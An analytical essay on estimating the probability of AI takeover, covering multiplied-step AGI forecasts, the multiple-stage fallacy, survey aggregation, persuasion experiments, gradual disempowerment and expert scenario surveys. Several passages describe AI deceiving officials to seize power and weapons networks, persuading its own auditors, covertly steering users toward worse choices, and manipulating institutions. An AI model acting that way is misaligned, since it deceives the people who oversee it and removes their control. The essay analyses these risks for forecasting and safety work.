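By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the success of all the earlier steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their estimates are, and that conditioning changed several of them. They expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than they do today if the world is on its way to transformative AGI, so they raised the probability of that step. They also expect such a world to have a higher risk of war and disruptive regulation, so they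 lowered other probabilities. Better technology has conflicting effects on pandemic risk, because it makes natural pandemics less dangerous and engineered ones more likely.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, in an article that listed six stages at which he might fail. A 50% chance of passing each stage gives about 1.6% overall. Trump won the nomination. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the article as an example of how listing stages can make almost anything look improbable.

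The main mistake is to multiply probabilities that aren't really conditional on the earlier steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's guess that Silver judged Trump's chances in the later stages by what he believed in August. Silver should have asked what he would believe about Trump, and about Republican voters, after watching Trump win all the earlier stages. One upset proves little, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but the mistake is real and easy to make.

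Fear of overconfidence makes the underestimate worse. The Arbital entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination in late March 2016. That implies something like an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and then a 90% chance of surviving the convention. Both numbers seem overconfident to anyone who has read that people are wrong too often when they claim to be 90% sure. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any step will give at most 11% to an outcome described in ten steps, and at most 1.2% if somebody splits the same story into twenty.

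A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would run on about one gaming graphics card, so it would need neither a large fall in running costs nor a huge expansion of chip production. If those two steps were certain and the other eight probabilities stayed the same, the product would be 5.4%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a long list of alternative routes can make a probability too high, just as a long list of requirements can make it too low. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%, so slight overestimates for each route add up to a large error.

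### The authors' defence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both charges. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but reply that they kept the steps general so that most routes to AGI would have to pass through them, whatever the algorithm. Their one firm technical assumption is that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on electrically powered transistors from expensive factories. That assumption is safe and doesn't rule out Byrnes's scenario, which conflicts only with their low probabilities for cheap running costs and enough chips.

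In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, they added another argument about conditioning. Training an early AGI might take between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations. If so, a forecaster can't assume that this AGI helps build the factories and power plants needed to train it, because it doesn't exist yet. The forecaster can assume help only from its predecessors, such as better narrow AI or AGI that costs more than a human. They thought experience with such systems made a sudden explosion in physical construction unlikely.

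The paper is right about the order of events, but it may underestimate how useful AGI's predecessors would be. An AI that designs chips and writes better training software could make AGI cheaper without any new construction.

Another commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* questioned the 60% probability given to the first step. The evidence for it was mostly about how often complicated projects go wrong, but later steps lower the estimate again for things going wrong, including algorithms that work but take too long. If some of the same failures are counted in two or three factors, the product is too small.

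### How far dependence could move the answer

Outsiders can't check whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders truly imagined each earlier step succeeding, but we can work out how much it would matter if they hadn't. If all ten figures were unconditional, the chance that every step succeeds could be anything up to the lowest figure, the 16% for running costs. Dependence between the steps could therefore raise their estimate fortyfold at most. Anyone who gives transformative AGI by 2043 more than a 16% chance has to disagree with their figure for running costs.

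The cost step also shows how much conditional and unconditional probabilities can differ. Cheap AGI is impossible without the algorithms and hard to imagine without fast learning, and those two steps have a joint probability of 24%. If cheap AGI had an unconditional probability of 16% and never happened without both, its probability given both would be 16/24, or 67%.

Suppose a forecaster accepts the first two figures but thinks that a world with fast-learning AGI would quickly make it cheap, and use it to design robots and chips. Raising cost to 60%, robots to 80% and chips and power to 75% gives

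0.60 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.38 ≈ 3.3%,

where 0.38 is the product of the five steps about derailment. That is eight times the original answer, and the forecaster has changed only three numbers. Dependence can also lower the product. If such powerful AI made governments much more likely to step in, and the chance of avoiding derailment by regulation fell from 70% to 40%, the 3.3% would drop to 1.9%.

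### The steps in late 2026

The cost step has changed most. OpenAI's internal model solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. At $25 an hour, $2,000 pays for 80 hours of human work, and mathematicians had surely spent far longer on each problem. Counting the model's unreported failures would raise its cost per success, but that cost would have to rise a great deal to exceed the human cost.

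Falling running costs also make this step more likely. Suppose the first system that can do nearly all cognitive work appears in 2033 and costs $25,000 an hour. It would have to become a thousand times cheaper to reach $25 an hour. If running costs keep falling about threefold a year, that would take a little over six years, so it would reach that price in 2039. The trend might not last, particularly if Byrnes is right about what drives it, but 16% now looks much too low for this step.

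The estimate of training computation also looks doubtful. A million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 95 years to reach even 3 × 10³⁰. Nobody has come close to that, yet language models already solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for years. Either AGI needs far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supposed, or present systems are still a long way from it. (Byrnes believes both.)

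As for algorithms, the AI Futures Project's forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. Byrnes rejects the premise that language models will reach that level, but his range of 5 to 25 years from 2025, spread evenly, would still put 65% of the probability before 2043. The 60% estimate for this step is therefore close to what a sceptic about language models might give, and a forecaster who takes the results of 2026 at face value should give a much higher one.

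The evidence on learning is mixed. Language models can now finish long video games, but they do it without changing their weights, and they still do worse at ordinary company work than on benchmarks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried about jobs that require long experience, and success at mathematics, where a computer can check every attempt, provides little evidence about such jobs.

Robots and factories are harder to judge from progress in software. But the number of chips needed depends on how much computation it takes to replace one worker, so anything that lowers running costs also makes the chip step easier. A forecaster who raises the probability of one of these steps but not the other is being inconsistent. Regulation may have become more of an obstacle, since OpenAI itself was calling for common safety limits by late 2026.

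Earlier success with the technology also makes avoiding derailment more likely, because a war in 2041 can't derail an AGI that arrived in 2033. The five derailment steps together give a 38% chance of avoiding derailment over the twenty years from 2023. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, the chance of avoiding all five for a third of it is 0.38^(1/3), or about 72%.

The second and third sets of numbers below are illustrations rather than anybody's published forecast.

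| Step | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Technical steps raised | Technology also ready much sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Fast learning | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Running cost | 16% | 70% | 70% |
| Robots | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| No derailment (five steps) | 38% | 38% | 72% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** | **10%** | **19%** |

No technical step in the last column is above 90%, and the product is almost fifty times the original estimate, though still well short of certainty. Nearly everything has to go right for cheap AGI with good robots to exist by 2043, and impressive results in mathematics don't change that.

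A takeover might not need an AI that meets the whole definition. An AI that cost $1,000 an hour and had no robots could still be better than any person at hacking, planning and persuasion. If we drop the steps for cost, robots, and chips and power, and keep the other 2023 figures, the product is 9%. This is only a rough guide to the probability Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would give to AGI as the partition defines it, because they chose the remaining figures for a chain that included the dropped steps. But it shows that their definition accounts for much of the gap between their forecast and those of other forecasters.

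### Spreading uncertainty over each step

Multiplying probabilities raises a different dispute when forecasters estimate whether people will lose control of AGI once it exists. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 readers of AI-risk forums, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates asked them about six steps adapted from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

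| Step, given AGI and all the earlier steps | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe AGI is at first much harder to build than unsafe AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets opportunities to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
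| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** |

When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%. The gap was wider for the self-described experts, at 29.6% from the steps and 39.1% from the direct question. Either the multiple-stage fallacy or routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out would produce gaps in this direction.

Bates's headline figure, however, was 1.6%. Bates got it with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplies the six answers together. Repeating this 5,000 times gives a distribution of risks instead of a single number.

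Low answers affect this distribution more than high ones. If six steps each have a probability of 60%, their product is 4.7%. Changing one step to 5% cuts the product to 0.4%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. Later steps can't make up for a very low one, because no probability exceeds 100%. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

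That conclusion about the typical simulation follows from the survey answers, but the 1.6% also depends on the choice to average the simulations using the geometric mean of odds. The odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% has odds of 1. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product, and very small values lower it greatly.

Imagine that a coin toss decides between two worlds, and that nobody can tell which one we are in. In one the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and in the other it is 50%. The ordinary mean is

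(0.1% + 50%) / 2 ≈ 25%.

The odds are about 0.001 and 1, and their geometric mean is √0.001 ≈ 0.032, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%.

Only the 25% figure works as a probability. Suppose an insurer who believes the 3% figure sells 2,000 policies at $4 each. Each policy covers a separate toss of this kind and pays $100 if a catastrophe follows. About 1,000 tosses lead to the safe world, where one catastrophe occurs, and about 1,000 lead to the dangerous world, where 500 occur. The insurer collects $8,000 and pays out about $50,100.

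Bates's own distribution has the same problem. If 5% of worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so the total must be more than 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the simulations is about 9.6%.

If the 5,000 simulations represent worlds we might be in, the law of total probability calls for the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of odds is often more accurate for combining several people's forecasts of the same event. Bates's data are opinions, so there is some case for using it here, although the simulations are not separate people's forecasts. Bates also warned against putting too much weight on any single average.

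The simulations also treat the six steps as independent, because they combine one person's answer to the first step with another person's answer to the second. Suppose an optimist gives every step 30% and a pessimist gives every step 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 0.07% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If the simulation picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the mean product is only 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Mixing the answers ignores the possibility that each person's view of AI may be right or wrong as a whole. For example, if AI turns out to be easy to control, several steps become less likely together.

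Bates checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers together. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the ordinary mean from 9.6% to about 17.3%. Using each respondent's own answers and the ordinary mean therefore gives nearly eleven times the headline figure of 1.6%.

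## Takeover without AGI: persuasion tools and misdirected narrow systems

The date of AGI matters less if people can lose control without it. Kokotajlo (2020) considered that possibility in *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he wrote several years before *AI 2027*. It discusses a prediction by Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, that software will one day take any conclusion and any audience as input and return the arguments most likely to convince that audience. Such software only has to be good at persuasion, so it could exist well before AGI.

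### How a persuasion tool could entrench an ideology

A political or religious movement could use a persuasion tool on its own members as well as on outsiders, making them more committed and harder to win back. An ideology whose supporters ran the big technology platforms would have a further advantage. The number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave. Opposing sides would then share fewer trusted sources and find it harder to agree on anything, including what to do about AGI when it came.

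Kokotajlo didn't expect persuasion tools to drive the world insane, one of the AI disasters Wei Dai had listed. He thought they would improve slowly and defences would improve too, so public reasoning would get worse without collapsing.

The subtitle of *Persuasion Tools* asks about "AI takeover without AGI or agency". A reader objected that the essay described something that makes other disasters more likely rather than a takeover, and Kokotajlo agreed that the label had been a mistake. He thought he had probably been referring to another argument, that what matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, and that a takeover is only the best-known way to reach it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's copy has "takeoff" instead of "AGI" in the subtitle, which fits the essay better because its argument doesn't require a sharp rise in capability.

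Another commenter doubted that the problem was about AI. They argued that some values spread more easily than others, and that people in a conflict already have reasons to promote the ones that spread best. A tool that tried to make people devote their lives to paperclips would lose to one that promoted something people already half believed. Kokotajlo accepted the point about paperclips but replied that technology might change faster than a culture can adapt to it.

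Most of these futures count as no takeover in the partition, because the people who hold the winning ideology are still in charge. Persuasion tools could still make the other pathways more likely. In the first section's invented example, the 16% for AGI soon was a 40% chance of early AGI multiplied by a 40% chance of a fast takeover after it. If entrenched factions raised the second figure to 45%, AGI soon would rise to 18%, an increase as large as the 2% that the example gave to non-AGI takeover.

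### Narrow systems and human planners

A narrow system might also disable human opposition directly. The LessWrong post *What is your timelines for ADI (artificial disempowering intelligence)?* defines a disempowering intelligence as one that treats the whole world as its environment, pushes that environment towards some task, and stops people from interfering. The chess program Stockfish already does all of this, but its environment is only a chessboard.

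One of the post's examples, IndustrialBot, understands energy, factories and weapons and controls robots well, but doesn't understand computer science or language. It treats humanity as a rational opponent with goals opposite to its own, and wins as it would win a strategy game. Another, PoliticalBot, understands little except human institutions, which it manipulates by email until they work for it and improve it.

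One reply to the post argued that nearly all such examples contain intermediate tasks that need AGI or something very close to it. IndustrialBot, for instance, would have to keep mines, repairs and supply lines going while people attacked them in ways it had never encountered. The reply made a partial exception for PoliticalBot, which could rely on the general intelligence of the people it controlled. That seems right, and it makes persuasion the most important skill to measure for this pathway.

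In another version, people do the planning for the AI. Joe Carlsmith, whose model Bates adapted for the survey on AI risk, argues that AI becomes dangerous when one system combines advanced capability, the ability to plan towards goals, and an understanding of how power would help it reach them. But an intelligence agency could own a system that is excellent at hacking and manipulation but makes no plans, while the agency's officers choose the targets and decide when to strike or hide. The Stuxnet program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges worked this way, with people doing all the planning. Such a system could arrive earlier than one with all three properties because there is less to build.

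The catastrophe could be as bad as any other, but people would usually be the ones seizing power. It belongs in the non-AGI pathway only if the officers also lose control, for example because they come to depend on advice they can't check. A forecaster who counts every human dictatorship built on AI as an AI takeover will give this pathway much too high a probability under this partition.

### Better than champion debaters

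Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested part of that prediction in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters who served as human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching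 tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in views, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
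| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems moved views by about 13 points on average, and no individual human did reliably better. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate.

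Flooding a willing reader with claims is a different skill from the one PoliticalBot needs, because it takes no deep understanding of that reader, let alone of how a ministry works. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that in an earlier large study, tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference.

The effects also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

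### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to hold a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that has to wait for a topic to come up naturally. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

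Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

The result depends on both how convincing the chatbot was and how often it had a chance to argue. A subject that seldom comes up gives it few chances, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a chatbot with an agenda on every subject its users raise.

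Hidden aims had a much larger effect when people asked for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and more than three-quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful.

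The two results are consistent if hidden persuasion works best on people who want an answer and don't already have one. The comparison is loose, because one experiment measured political opinions after eight weeks and the other measured preferences immediately after a consultation. Still, an official who asks an AI which of four contractors to hire is more like the person buying a fitness tracker than like a voter with settled views on tax.

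### Little sign of it in elections

Real-world evidence fits the findings of Velez and colleagues better than the 13-point shifts. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026), the source of the 49% estimate for software intelligence explosions, looked for effects in the American midterm elections and found almost none. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, the average shift among the voters it texted would have been about 0.2 points.

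Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. According to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. This is weaker evidence, because candidates lose for many reasons and advertisements can't respond to viewers. Simon cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is far too small to give one side control of a country.

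The evidence on defences against AI persuasion is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which reading a general warning before talking to a persuasive AI gave people some protection. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

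Kokotajlo's 2020 forecast has held up on the effects of persuasion tools but looks too cautious about AI's ability to persuade. According to Tadepalli, AI went from matching ordinary persuaders to beating the best available ones in a couple of years. Public opinion has still changed little, mainly because attention is scarce.

### Fast and slow loss of control

Mass persuasion could cause a fast takeover only if it changed the opinions of much of a population within months and those changes lasted while opponents used the same tools. This looks very unlikely given the experiments, because most of the effect disappears within months, most people don't reply, and those who do can talk to an opponent's chatbot the next day.

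A takeover that works by persuading a few people is harder to dismiss. A small group of officials or engineers may decide whether to shut a system down, and they may choose to consult AI for hours every day. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a system with the wrong goals could persuade its auditors. Their participants were strangers with at most £1 at stake, so the size of that danger is still a guess. Changing what people think also may not be enough to change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour, but these effects did not track the effects on attitudes, and the fact-heavy style that works best on opinions worked less well on actions.

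If the one-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured over eight weeks recurred every eight weeks without fading, it would add up to six or seven points a year on a single issue. Nobody has shown that it would, and the follow-up data suggest that the effect fades a good deal. But a company whose chatbot serves hundreds of millions of people could keep trying to persuade them for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies building these systems can choose which positions the systems argue for. Any loss of control by this route would be slow, and at first it would benefit people rather than AI systems.

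### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) includes persuasion in a broader argument that incremental progress in AI could slowly erode human control and end in an existential catastrophe without any system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to keep people satisfied.

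Competition keeps the process going. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage over firms that don't. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms depends less on its citizens, who then have less power to demand that it slow automation. This can happen without any AI being hostile, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic branch that ends with AI having displaced people from paid work, so that they can't afford what they need to survive. It also describes how smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some critical event triggers a catastrophe.

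Most of the probability of gradual disempowerment belongs under slow takeover, because the process doesn't require a sharp rise in capability. A sudden collapse at the end would not make the takeover fast, because its speed is measured from the rise in capability to the loss of control. Whether AGI exists by then doesn't affect this classification.

If AI sped up research as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, institutions might hand over most of their decisions to AI within two or three years. But AI that did so much research would probably be AGI or close to it, so these futures would mostly fall under "AGI soon" or "AGI hard".

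*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption also makes it hard to classify them as scenarios without AGI, because if progress continues for the decades it might take to erode human influence, AGI will probably arrive before the erosion is complete. Very little of Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore supports a fast takeover without AGI.

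### Where AGI begins

Kokotajlo and the post on disempowering intelligence both described specialised tools that would arrive before general ones. The best persuaders of 2026 were instead general-purpose language models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade. The same kind of system proves theorems but still struggles with much ordinary company work. It is neither narrow nor fully general, so the probability a forecaster gives to the non-AGI pathway depends on whether they call such a system AGI.

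In one hypothetical scenario, a system in 2030 beats nearly every specialist at mathematics, programming, hacking and written persuasion, but can't do jobs that take a person months to learn. After a sharp improvement, it deceives a few officials and takes over the networks that run power stations and weapons, and people never get them back. Its successors don't learn the remaining jobs until 2033.

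| Definition of AGI | Did AGI exist when people lost control? | Pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes | AGI soon |
| Does nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people | No | Non-AGI takeover |

The first definition is MacAskill and Moorhouse's, interpreted to let a system qualify despite some serious gaps. The second is the one used in the partition. If the takeover had come in 2034 instead, after another sharp improvement, it would still count as AGI soon under the first definition but as AGI hard under the second. A stricter definition therefore shifts some probability from AGI soon to each of the other two pathways.

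Switching definitions can move a lot of probability compared with what the non-AGI pathway starts with. Take the invented figures of 16% for AGI soon, 5% for AGI hard and 2% for non-AGI takeover, and suppose the forecaster used the looser definition. If a quarter of the 16% comes from futures like the 2030 story, the stricter definition moves four points from AGI soon to non-AGI takeover. AGI soon falls to 12% and non-AGI takeover rises to 6%, while the total stays at 23%. The forecaster still expects the same events, but the non-AGI share of the total rises from about 9% to 26%.

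More extreme definitions of AGI could give the non-AGI pathway almost none of the probability or most of it. One person who replied to the disempowering-intelligence post gave such systems the same arrival date as AGI, because any that appeared in practice would, in their view, be AGI. Anyone who holds that view consistently should give the non-AGI pathway almost no probability. The post itself required AGI to do everything humanity can do, including juggling and washing the dishes in any house. Under that definition, the pathway might get most of the total probability.

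### Putting a number on it

Published arguments for this pathway are of little help in estimating its probability. Kokotajlo described the direction and rough size of the change he expected but gave no odds of a takeover. The disempowering-intelligence post asked readers for dates, but neither it nor the replies gave a probability. The experiments measure shifts in opinion, and there is no accepted formula for converting those shifts into a chance of losing control.

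A forecaster could estimate the probability of this pathway from how many years dangerous systems exist before AGI arrives. Suppose each such year has a 0.2% chance of a fast takeover (an invented figure). The pathway then has a probability of about 0.6% if AGI arrives after three years and about 3% if it arrives after fifteen. Someone who finds the two dates equally likely should estimate 1.8%, and someone who gives the early date an 80% chance should estimate about 1.1%.

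On this reasoning, the AI Futures Project's move to earlier dates in November 2026 should lower the probability of the non-AGI pathway as well as AGI hard, since it leaves less time for anything to go wrong before AGI. Byrnes's view implies a longer wait. But if language models are about to stall, as he believes, systems during that wait will also be weaker, and 0.2% a year may be too high for them.

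## Two expert surveys that divide probability among scenarios

Writers who argue for one pathway to a takeover rarely put numbers on the others. A survey can supply those numbers by asking many experts how likely each scenario on the same list is. In 2021, researchers asked experts which scenario would be the cause if AI led to a catastrophe. Since 2025, a larger panel has instead forecast how fast AI will progress and how much harm would follow at different speeds.

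### Blame for an imagined catastrophe

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent the 2021 survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. They then gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios".

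| Scenario | What happens | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than people and takes over | 16% |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | People leave more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, and gradually lose their influence | 18% |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | AI systems that seek influence spread through society until people can't control them | 16% |
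| War | AI makes a war between humans more likely or more destructive | 15–18% |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to do enormous harm | 15–18% |
| Other scenarios | Anything else | 25% |

These figures are shares of an assumed catastrophe, so they don't show how likely the respondents thought one was.

Only "Superintelligence" clearly describes a fast takeover. It specifies no date, so it covers both AGI soon and AGI hard. The two "failure" scenarios come from an essay by Paul Christiano and mostly describe slower change. No scenario has narrow systems taking over, so respondents had to put that possibility under "other".

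The median answers were lower than the means, at 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". They add up to between 70% and 82.5%. Medians don't have to add up to 100%, even when each person's answers do. If three people each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%, for a total of 30%. Similarly, the survey's medians for the first three scenarios in the table add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave those three a total of 50%.

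If every respondent had given every scenario a probability, and each person's probabilities had added up to 100%, the means would also add up to 100%. The published means add up to slightly more, even allowing for rounding, so some respondents must have skipped scenarios or given probabilities that didn't add up to 100%.

The scenarios overlap, which would have made it hard to divide probability among them. For example, a government might misuse AI to start a war, and influence-seeking AI systems might take over during it. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive. They wrote that they would do many things differently in another survey, and advised readers to treat the results only as signposts.

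Their definition of an AI catastrophe was also very wide, covering any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe AGI would have prevented if someone had built one. The researchers agreed that they should have been clearer, but guessed that few respondents had thought of such cases.

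In the same survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since starting work in the field. They may have come to doubt a fast takeoff, or they may have become more worried about something else happening first, which would reduce the share for "Superintelligence" even if they found a sudden takeoff as plausible as ever.

### Did the list make the averages equal?

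Dividing 100% equally among six options gives each 16.7%. The means for the five named scenarios were all within two percentage points of that, so respondents may have based their numbers on how many options were listed.

The psychologists Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described this tendency in 2005 and called it partition dependence. They suggested that people start by giving every listed option an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Splitting one option into two therefore raises the total probability people give it. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

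Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had described a related effect in 1994. When they asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. Describing the parts of an event, or "unpacking" it, brings to mind possibilities that people overlook when they consider the event as a whole.

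The individual answers to the 2021 survey are good evidence that respondents did not simply split 100% equally among the scenarios. Of the respondents, 77% gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and 51% gave 5% or less to at least two. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The mean absolute deviation, or average distance of the answers from their mean, was between 9 and 18 percentage points. It would have been zero if everyone had agreed, and about 28 if respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option.

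A simple model gives a rough limit on the effect of the list. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of an equal split among n options and the respondent's real belief:

answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

With six options, an answer of 5% or less requires w to be at most 0.3, even if the respondent's real belief is zero. So in this model the 77% put no more than 30% of the weight on the equal split. The averages were probably close together mainly because strong but different views cancelled out. Clarke and colleagues also chose the five scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions, so each was likely to have some supporters.

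Even a weight of 0.3 could distort a forecast of the pathways, such as that of someone who really believes that the non-AGI pathway accounts for 9% of the probability of a fast takeover.

| Options on the list | Reported share for non-AGI takeover |
|---|---|
| Takeover with AGI; takeover without AGI | 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 9% ≈ 21% |
| AGI soon; AGI hard; takeover without AGI | 0.3 × 33% + 0.7 × 9% ≈ 16% |
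| Four AGI pathways; takeover without AGI | 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 9% ≈ 12% |

Measuring such an effect reliably requires giving different lists to randomly chosen groups, but the 2021 survey used only one list. Some respondents may have relied heavily on it, since respondents' median confidence in their own answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The large figure for "other" is hard to interpret. Splitting it into specific scenarios would probably have raised its total. But some of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" were variations on the named ones, and reclassifying those would have lowered the total.

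### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. It also has 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

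Instead of listing kinds of catastrophe, the institute described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Software | Research | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | It writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | They make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help |
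| Moderate | It can do almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | With human assistants, it makes rapid improvements to existing technology | They do the same chores in any American home as well as most people |
| Rapid | It outperforms every human freelancer | It does years of research in days, weeks or months | They do the chores in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

Each panelist predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match at the end of 2030. On average, they predicted that 28% would choose slow and 23% rapid, which leaves about 49% for moderate.

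A reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, and put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. If even the slowest option involves a lot of progress, respondents may come to see that much progress as normal. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. The author added that some people had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

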